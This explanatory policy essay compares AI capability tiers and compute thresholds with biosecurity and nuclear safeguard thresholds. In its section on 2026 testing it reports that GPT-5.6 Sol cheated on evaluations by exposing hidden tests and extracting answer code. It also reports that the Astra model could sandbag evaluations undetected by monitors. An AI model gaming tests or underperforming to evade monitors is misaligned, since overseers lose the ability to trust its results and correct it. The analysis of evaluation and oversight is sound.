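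Biology is only part of the decision to list a pathogen as a select agent. *Trimming tiers*, an article on the select agent rules, counts 46 agents on the list in 1996, 79 by 2008, and 66 after a 2010 presidential order to shorten it. These changes did not reflect changes in how dangerous the microbes were. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains that officials weigh public perception, economic damage, intelligence reports and the supply of countermeasures alongside virulence. "Select agent" is therefore a policy label that no laboratory test could assign.

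The committee thought a backward-looking list suited its purpose. The rules exist to keep known candidates for biological weapons away from people who would use them, mainly by tracking who holds and transfers each stock. Someone who wants a weapon also needs some assurance that it will work, and a microbe with a track record offers that.

The list works less well when an organism has no record or its name is in doubt. It doesn't cover newly found or newly made microbes until officials add them. Altered microbes are harder to place, because organisms vary continuously while taxonomists sort them into separate named groups. The committee found no clear rule for how much a genetic sequence could differ from a listed virus before it stopped being that virus, or how much of the genome a laboratory had to hold before it counted as having the virus. These questions became practical once companies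 began making DNA to order, because a customer could then try to obtain a listed agent's genes without going to a registered laboratory.

### The 2010 study of genetic sequences

In 2006 a federal advisory board suggested replacing the list of names with a system based on features that scientists could predict from an organism's genes, such as virulence. The committee had to identify the scientific advances this would require. It concluded that nobody could build such a system at the time, and that building one might not be possible for decades or even more than a century.

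The committee started by ranking prediction problems by difficulty. The easiest is predicting what a single protein does, followed by a group of proteins that act together, then a whole organism growing alone under controlled conditions. The hardest is predicting how an organism interacts with another in its natural environment, and infectious disease belongs there. Whether a microbe makes someone ill depends on that person's defences as well as on the microbe's genes, so even a perfect reading of the genome leaves out much of what matters. For the foreseeable future, the committee wrote, "the only reliable predictor of the hazard" would be experience with the agent itself. Breaking the select agent rules can mean ten years in prison, so the rules must be definite about what they cover, and a forecast gives only a probability.

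The committee did think regulators could classify sequences. Classification means checking whether a new sequence closely resembles those of a known family, which software could already do well in 2010. A DNA company could use it to decide whether an order counted as a listed virus. For unlisted sequences that might contribute to a weapon, the committee sketched a "yellow flag" database that would offer guidance without the force of law. It recommended neither scheme outright, because it had not studied the costs. Classification would also have fallen well short of what the advisory board wanted, because it covers only what is already listed and its close relatives.

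The National Research Council committee had another reason for caution. A program that could predict from a genome whether an organism is dangerous could also help someone design a dangerous one. The committee therefore opposed research aimed solely at predicting which organisms belong on the list. People who test AI models face a milder form of the same problem, since the direct way to find out whether a model can write attack code is to have it write some.

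### Proteins that resemble nothing on file

Some of this is out of date. By 2010 scientists had designed only a handful of proteins that fold in new ways, and the committee took this as a sign that a designed pathogen was far off. AI tools now design working proteins that differ considerably from any in nature.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders by comparing them with known proteins of concern, which is the kind of classification the committee had in mind. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether this still works. They used openly available design software to produce altered versions of such proteins on a computer, and found that the companies' screening tools could not reliably detect them. They then helped develop and deploy patches that greatly improved detection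 of the versions most likely to keep their function.

The study, published in *Science*, is evidence of a gap in screening but does not show that anyone could exploit it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but noted that turning a computer's design into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs might be impractical to make. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought the harder task would be predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet.

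Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, propose to get there gradually. They would first ask whether a screener can confidently exclude one particular harmful function, rather than what a protein does in general. A specialised program would classify the function as absent, probably present or undetermined, and a human reviewer would check the order in either of the last two cases. They would begin with toxins, which scientists understand best, and leave more complicated functions, such as evading the immune system, until later. They say it is still an open question how far general prediction can go. The committee's pessimism therefore now looks too strong for single proteins, the easiest case in its ranking, but its conclusion about whole pathogens stands.

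Biologists are growing dissatisfied with lists of named pathogens. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* repeats the complaint that these lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses, and recommends judging biological AI models by what they enable people to do. That requires a definition of a dangerous function and a way to test for it. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, report that the field still lacks a workable definition of what makes a sequence a concern, three years after the end of a large American intelligence programme on the subject. Regulators of general-purpose AI have to judge models by what they enable from the start, because there is no list of known dangerous models.

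### What training compute predicts

A virologist with a new virus can at least compare it with known viruses. A developer about to train a new AI model can forecast one thing well, the model's average error at predicting the next fragment of text, which is the task it is trained on. Researchers found around 2020 that this error falls along a smooth curve as training compute, data and model size increase. A developer can therefore train a few small models and estimate the error of a large one before paying to train it.

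The curve does not show which abilities a model will gain as its error falls. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made this point in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), using as one example three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Researchers began to call abilities that appeared this way "emergent", and the word soon entered arguments for regulation, because an ability that arrives without warning might be dangerous.

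Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five characters and a model gets each one right with probability p. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives the model a score of p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden jump even though the skill improved steadily. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

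This was a good correction, but it should reassure regulators less than it might seem to, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack has not taken over the network. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, so these numbers only illustrate how small improvements per step can greatly increase the success rate of the whole attack. Someone measuring each step would have seen the rise coming, provided they knew which steps to measure.

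Compute thresholds do not identify a model's hazards in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that when California legislators first proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2024, no research had singled out models above it as especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. Supporters of the bill, which the governor vetoed, mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. Weeks later OpenAI released o1, which improved largely because a new training method taught it to reason at length before answering. Legislators could have used a count of operations to estimate roughly what the next model would cost, but not to predict that it would be much better at writing software.

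### What testers found in 2026

Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its training budget, so developers and governments test for them. The results can be unsettled even when some of the most experienced testers are involved, as several 2026 tests of some of the year's most capable models show.

AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack that it later used to test open-weight models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts had already shown progress, as Schaeffer and his co-authors would predict, whereas the score on a test that recorded only complete takeovers would have gone from 0% to 30%.

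AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, two equally good versions would produce a gap that wide in the later one's favour almost one time in five by luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had failed at it. Epoch AI likewise rates the April version, which went to selected outside partners, as much stronger than the early one. Both versions had the same name, so assigning tiers by name, as biology does, would have put two levels of ability in one tier.

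Even the earlier failure at "Cooling Tower" was ambiguous. The simulation involves industrial control systems, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that an attacker must cross first, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Success was also ambiguous, because the simulated networks have no defenders and the model faces no penalty for careless moves that would set off an alarm in a real company.

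METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it submitted code that exposed the hidden tests used to mark its work, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The result depends on what one does with those attempts:

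| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The middle interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. More testing would not settle which row is right, because they measure different things. A company that wants software written should count cheating as failure, while a regulator worried about break-ins might reasonably count finding an unintended way into the answers as success.

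METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is probably sound, but METR extrapolated from the long-term trend across earlier models and relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under examination. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

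### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI sorts its own models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself, and defines two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in self-improvement.

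On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its next model, Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations from the previous few days and a conclusion the company reached the night before. Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

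The firm finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that took up the extra weeks. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but the company worried that the model might have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI therefore built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than Sol on this benchmark, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI released Astra two days after the finding, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

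This is about as careful as any company has publicly been in classifying its own model, and it took 25 days from suspicion to finding, but it still leaves questions that a licensing authority would have to answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately score badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and says that Astra generally respects restrictions better than Sol. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low ability than it was a few years ago, a problem virologists don't have when they test a virus.

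A licence that a developer applies for at release can also come too late. When OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process". The company believed the danger was already present inside its own buildings. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued a year earlier that dangerous properties would probably appear during training, when they are hardest to identify.

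### Tools added after the test

Even if the tests are good and the developer is honest, the results apply only to the model as tested, with the software and computing power the testers gave it. Both the software and the computing power can change the next day.

A model on its own only produces text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, which passes its commands to tools such as a terminal or a web browser, returns the results, and lets it try again. OpenAI's definition of what Astra can do therefore includes the phrase "with the right tools and access". A better scaffold may keep notes for the model, run many copies at once, or check each result before going on, all without changing the model's weights.

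Repeated attempts matter most where an attacker can tell success from failure, as with an exploit that either opens the target or does not. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one success. Anyone with money for inference compute can buy those attempts. AISI caps its standard hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that its results underestimate the models because of the cap and its simple scaffold. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. It allows 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

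Fine-tuning changes the weights and can add abilities, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model after the regulator has assessed it. A compute threshold can count the compute used in fine-tuning, as the American state laws do, but a new scaffold or a bigger inference budget uses no training compute and so cannot move a model into a higher tier under such a threshold. A regulator could require testers to use the best available tools, but not tools that do not exist yet.

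### Biosafety levels for AI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels used for pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level had its own rules for securing the model's weights and for release, and the company promised to pause if a model's abilities advanced beyond what its safeguards could handle. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute and use the results to set the level.

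Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and above because nobody yet knew what such models would do. The four biosafety levels drew on decades of experience with laboratory infections, and BSL-4 was developed around viruses that had already killed people. A biosafety level also depends partly on the laboratory procedure, a factor that Anthropic's levels largely left out.

Anthropic first applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models.

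In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely on published roadmaps for safety work and periodic reports on risk. The news site Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped on its own while rivals pressed ahead.

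Another reason the company gave bears directly on grading by hazard. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models had become good enough at biology to pass the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to prove that it was high. Better evidence required laboratory trials with human volunteers, which took so long that stronger models were released before the results came in.

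Critics concentrated on the dropped pledge. The AI publication Transformer titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR worried, also in *Time*, that without clear thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no point at which anyone had to stop. His objection is strong because it holds even if the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic says. A threshold that is hard to assess can still force a debate at a definite moment, which a periodic report may not do.

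The first of Anthropic's two reasons, the difficulty of interpreting the tests, would trouble any regulator because it comes from the models themselves. The second, competition, is a reason for a company to abandon a voluntary rule, and it would matter much less if the rule bound everyone. For example, a laboratory without a BSL-4 suite may not handle Ebola virus even if a rival laboratory does.

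### Strict until shown otherwise

Biologists treat an unknown organism as dangerous first and relax precautions later. Under the US government's biosafety manual, laboratories should handle a microbe closely related to a BSL-4 agent at BSL-4 until they have enough data to confirm or change the level. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI with Astra in August 2026, so the approach is already in use for closed models.

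Provisionally assigning a strict tier to an untested model has drawbacks that biology mostly avoids. Strict rules for a popular model affect millions of users, rather than the few laboratories that work with a virus. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. A virus's provisional level also comes to an end, because the virus stays much the same while scientists study it. Anthropic says the evidence about a model tends to arrive when its successor is already on sale. A model's provisional tier may therefore become permanent, or lapse because the company has lost interest.

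The alternative is to wait for harm before regulating, as with the select agent list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, rejects that approach for AI. It argues that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms, since some harms could be irreversible. It accepts that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary", and would let officials adjust the cutoff or replace the measure it is based on.

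In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that while the risks remain poorly understood, the law should state broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and regulators should closely watch how developers apply them. Specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. This approach fits the state of the science better than fixed tiers, but it depends heavily on regulators. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Unless regulators build up their capacity quickly, companies will decide what the principles mean.

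### Triggers that name the harm

Lawmakers could also write the danger itself into the statute instead of relying on a proxy. Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft federal bill of this kind. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could prohibit a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same scale of harm that California's law uses. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

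Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department registry would examine the developers. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The draft bars every other agency and official from doing so, and it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government itself stop the deployment of dangerous models.

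A trigger like this never covers a harmless model by mistake, and it does not become outdated as training methods change. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible". Reporters pointed out that the threshold is high and that a company the law would regulate had written it.

The word "imminent" makes the standard harder to meet than the casualty figures do. Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, but the company released it with safeguards and said that the risk was low enough, so a judge might well find that it poses no imminent threat. By the time a threat is plainly imminent, somebody has probably already obtained the model. The judge would also be relying on evidence like METR's table. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted in 2025 that lawmakers could write triggers around dangerous properties while experts still disagreed about what those properties were and how to measure them.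 The draft names outcomes, so it doesn't have to define the properties, but the court would still have to decide how to measure them.

Another objection is that if the government can act only on a finding of danger, developers have an incentive to avoid one. They can test less, choose easier tests, or stop testing when the results become worrying. The state laws, under which large developers write their own thresholds for dangerous capability, have the same weakness. Older triggers are much harder to avoid this way. A laboratory must register its anthrax whether or not it studies it, because the rule covers named pathogens, and a nuclear operator who skips an inventory has already broken the rules.

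Companies do have reasons to test for hazards anyway, including their reputations, their liability and the conscience of their staff. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra though no law required it to, and that candour delayed the launch by weeks. A company in a closer race, or one facing a court order and not just a postponed launch, might be less willing to run the tests.

Lawmakers could discourage developers from leaving models untested by requiring evaluations at fixed points in training, with evaluators whom the developer does not choose, and by putting any untested model in the strictest tier until the results are in. The developer would then need evidence to move a model out of that tier, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to have evidence before it can act. Developers would have a reason to test under such a rule, but also a reason to prefer tests that find nothing,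 so the evaluators would need the best tools, plenty of inference compute and a way to detect a model that is scoring badly on purpose.

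## Keeping the number valid: critical mass and training compute

Judging a model's abilities is difficult, so most AI laws instead count the operations used to train it. The count is useful only while the same number of operations produces roughly the same ability. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium stays valid because that amount can do today what it could do in 1945. Nothing in nature ties 10²⁵ operations to a particular ability, and AI companies pay engineers to get more ability out of each operation.

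### Eight kilograms or one

A lump of plutonium sustains a chain reaction if, on average, the neutrons from each splitting nucleus split at least one more nucleus. The critical mass is the mass of the smallest lump that can do this, and it is fixed for a given shape, density and surroundings. A bomb-maker can use less plutonium by compressing it harder, so the amount a bomb needs depends on skill as well as physics.

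Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the IAEA had assumed too little skill among bomb makers. They worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, which in August 1994 asked the agency to cut its significant quantities from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to 3 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with 3 kg would still have exploded with the force of 1,000 tons of high explosive. American designers had achieved about the same yield with 1 to 2 kg in tests in 1951.

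The IAEA's figure goes back to a 1967 United Nations document. The agency accepted that nuclear-weapon states could make a weapon with less material, but treated their techniques as special cases. Cochran and Paine replied that much of the knowledge behind these techniques had since become public and that safeguards also covered technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany.

The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that its member states set them. He estimated that a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million a year spent on inspections. The head of safeguards wrote to the NRDC that repeated reviews of mass, isotopes, weapons technology and cost had never found enough reason for a change. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting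 a loss of any size, so 8 kg is not the point at which detection becomes possible.

To show what the change would mean for a plant, Cochran and Paine described a small fuel factory, much like the one at Tokai, where 15 kg of plutonium builds up in the equipment each year and the operator can measure it to within 10%. An inspector working to 8 kg would not have to worry until the uncertainty reached 7.5 kg after five years, but one working to 1 kg would have to demand a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. An executive at the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels told the *New York Times* that the NRDC's proposal would wreck the industry's economics, and he or she suspected that this was the aim.

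Outside experts disagreed about lowering the plutonium figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted it cut to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, thought it unclear that terrorists could do what experienced designers could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". The US Department of Energy now uses 4 kg for its own purposes, according to George Moore of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who estimates that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it did the same. The IAEA still listed 8 kg in 2022.

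Cochran and Paine seem to have had the stronger technical argument, and the IAEA's number partly reflects what its members will pay for. But the two sides' figures differed by a factor of eight at most, and they disagreed about how much skill to assume in a bomb maker. The IAEA's figure became somewhat more lenient as design knowledge spread, but a regulator who had chosen 1 kg in 1951 would still have a sound number.

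### Fifty times less electricity

The nuclear figures stayed stable even as nuclear technology changed. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. The industry measures the effort in separative work units, which depend on how much uranium the plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5%, typical of reactor fuel, takes 7.9 units if the plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in its waste.

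Early commercial plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and took about 2,500 kWh of electricity per unit. Modern plants spin the gas in centrifuges and use about 50 kWh. The kilogram of fuel therefore took nearly 20,000 kWh by diffusion and takes about 400 by centrifuge. A year's fuel for a typical large reactor needs about 140,000 units, or 350 million kWh by diffusion and 7 million by centrifuge.

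Suppose a treaty from the gaseous diffusion era had limited a country's enrichment plants to 350 million kWh a year, enough to enrich fuel for one reactor. By switching to centrifuges, the country could fuel fifty reactors without breaking the treaty. The IAEA's figures don't have this problem because they apply to the material produced, and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is equally dangerous however much electricity was used to enrich it.

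Cheaper enrichment made the IAEA's work harder. Diffusion limited enrichment to the major industrial nations because only they could supply the power, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*. The French plant at Tricastin needed the output of three or four reactors to run at full capacity. Centrifuge plants are also economical at a smaller scale, so a state can hide one more easily. The threshold for enriched uranium remained valid, but more countries could reach it in secret.

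Diplomats have sometimes limited enrichment effort directly. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed about 5,000 centrifuges of the country's oldest type to operate at its main enrichment site. It also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium and restricted research on advanced centrifuges, because each one does more enrichment work. AI laws that count training compute limit effort too, but none restricts research into more efficient training, and few people would want one to.

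### How fast a compute threshold decays

Suppose an ability takes C operations to produce today, and methods improve so that each year the same ability takes only 1/g as many. After t years it takes

C(t) = C / gᵗ

and the requirement falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. Researchers have estimated g in several ways.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how many operations it took to train a program to the accuracy of AlexNet, which set the standard for recognising objects in photographs in 2012. It found that by 2019 developers could reach that accuracy with one forty-fourth of the operations AlexNet had needed. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7.

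Language models have no single target of that kind, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's error at guessing the next piece of text:

error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other four are constants estimated from the data. The error falls as either N or D grows. To capture progress, they treated each year's better methods as if they increased N and D by a constant percentage. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two gains multiply to give the saving in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, rounds this to a threefold reduction each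 year.

A more recent estimate relies on tests of ability instead of text prediction. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range, since weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

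where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and a sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula contains neither dates nor compute, so the researchers could afterwards compare capability with compute without having assumed the answer. Their estimate of g is about 6, with a range from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

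In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave the highest estimates of g, 16 to 60. These are for catch-up progress, meaning how fast other developers can match an ability that a leading model has already shown.

The table applies each estimate to the EU's threshold. The last column shows how many operations it would take in August 2026 to match what 10²⁵ operations could produce in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force.

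| What the researchers measured | g | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 4.4 years | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Catch-up, low estimate | 16 | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² |
| Catch-up, high estimate | 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

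By the catch-up estimates, training a model as capable as those the EU had in mind for its upper tier would now take fewer than 10²³ operations, the Commission's rough floor for counting as a general-purpose model. If training efficiency triples each year, it improves eightfold in under two years. The NRDC's and the IAEA's figures for the nuclear material needed for a weapon also differ by a factor of eight.

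### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. In 2024 Ho and colleagues measured text prediction and deliberately left out everything after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and methods that get a model to reason in steps. These add a great deal to what a model can do and raise benchmark scores, so one would expect the benchmark study to give a higher figure. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) warns that even within one field, measured progress is highly sensitive to the benchmark and score that researchers choose.

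Catch-up is faster because a follower knows that the ability is achievable, can read what others have published, and can distil the leader's model. Followers can also aim at the benchmarks themselves, so a model that matches an older leader on public tests with less compute may be weaker in use. The longer lag of open models on private tests suggests this. The 16-to-60 range is therefore probably too high as a measure of real ability. But it is also the estimate closest to what a regulator needs, because a tier fails when someone can produce a known dangerous ability below its compute threshold.

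Progress may also not happen at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compared old and new designs at several scales. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain, counted in multiples, came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains since 2014, and found no sign of a slowdown after it arrived.

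If the experimenters are right, a compute threshold could stay roughly valid for years and then fail suddenly when someone invents a better design. An annual review would work well enough if the threshold became outdated gradually, but a sudden failure could go unnoticed for many months.

In the experiments, the gains were also smaller at small scale. For training runs of around 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by today's standards, better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20. Extending the 2024 formula from 2014 to 2023 gives a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues were cautious about that figure because nothing in their data showed a saving so large, and they found no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. The decay formula is therefore safest to use over a few years and for savings of a factor of ten or a hundred, and it gives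 no reason to expect that a hobbyist will soon train a frontier model on one computer.

### Reasoning models

Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by making the first stage of training bigger. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, released that September, departed from this pattern. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the small and cheap o1-mini scores 2.16 at its highest setting, while GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out five months later, scores 2.09. The scores are nearly equal, but a system that ranked models by training compute would not have placed the two so close together.

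Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65, which puts it ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the best models gain in a year. A regulator who looked only at compute would have watched GPT-4.5 more closely.

These scores somewhat favour reasoning models, because most benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that extra reasoning helps most on such problems. GPT-4.5 may have had strengths that the benchmarks missed. But a computer can also check success at many of the tasks that worry regulators, including hacking.

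Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve a model's performance as much as training it with 3 to 10 times as much compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American states' threshold. By that estimate, using ten times the usual inference compute on each hard question could make it perform like a model trained with between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations. The gain often levels off after a few more tenfold increases, and the extra compute costs money for every question, so this is an expensive way to serve millions of customers. But as Ord observes, someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions. With extra inference compute, more models would be capable enough for that person.

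Companies also use inference during training, running a model many times and teaching it, or its successor, from the best results. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main run, arguing that later training usually added about 1%. By 2025, according to reports that Ord cites, xAI had used roughly as much compute on later training for its Grok 4 model as on the main run, about 10²⁶ operations. Counting only the main run would have missed about half the total, so lawmakers in Brussels and the three American states were right to include later training.

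However, the correction is smaller than it looks, because missing half the operations throws the count off by a factor of two, while better methods can throw it off by more than that in a year. Ord also thinks Grok 4's performance did not improve much given the extra compute, perhaps because this kind of training is so inefficient. If so, counting every operation would overstate the model's ability.

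Because of the same shift, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the EU's presumption, which applies to the cumulative compute used for training, could cover what makes a reasoning model capable unless regulators stretched its wording quite far. He expected the number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a clear cutoff. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier once success no longer required the largest training run. He thought the Commission had implicitly been tracking companies by reputation, and that it could hardly do so with many more of them.

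### Does a first filter survive?

Heim and Koessler made the best defence of compute thresholds, and they conceded most of this. They proposed the threshold only as a first filter, with tests of each model to follow, and they expected gains in efficiency to erode it. They argued that the erosion would probably be gradual, and they distinguished it from evasion, since the methods improve for everyone. Regulators could update the number and, as compute became a worse guide, pair it with other measures, such as the number of users or a model's test results. Other measures track risk better, but a filter has to work before a model is trained, when nobody can test it.

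Flagging a harmless model does limited damage, because Heim and Koessler would let regulators lift any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Growing efficiency instead makes the filter miss dangerous models, and the later stages of the scheme cannot correct that, because nobody runs the tests that would have revealed the danger.

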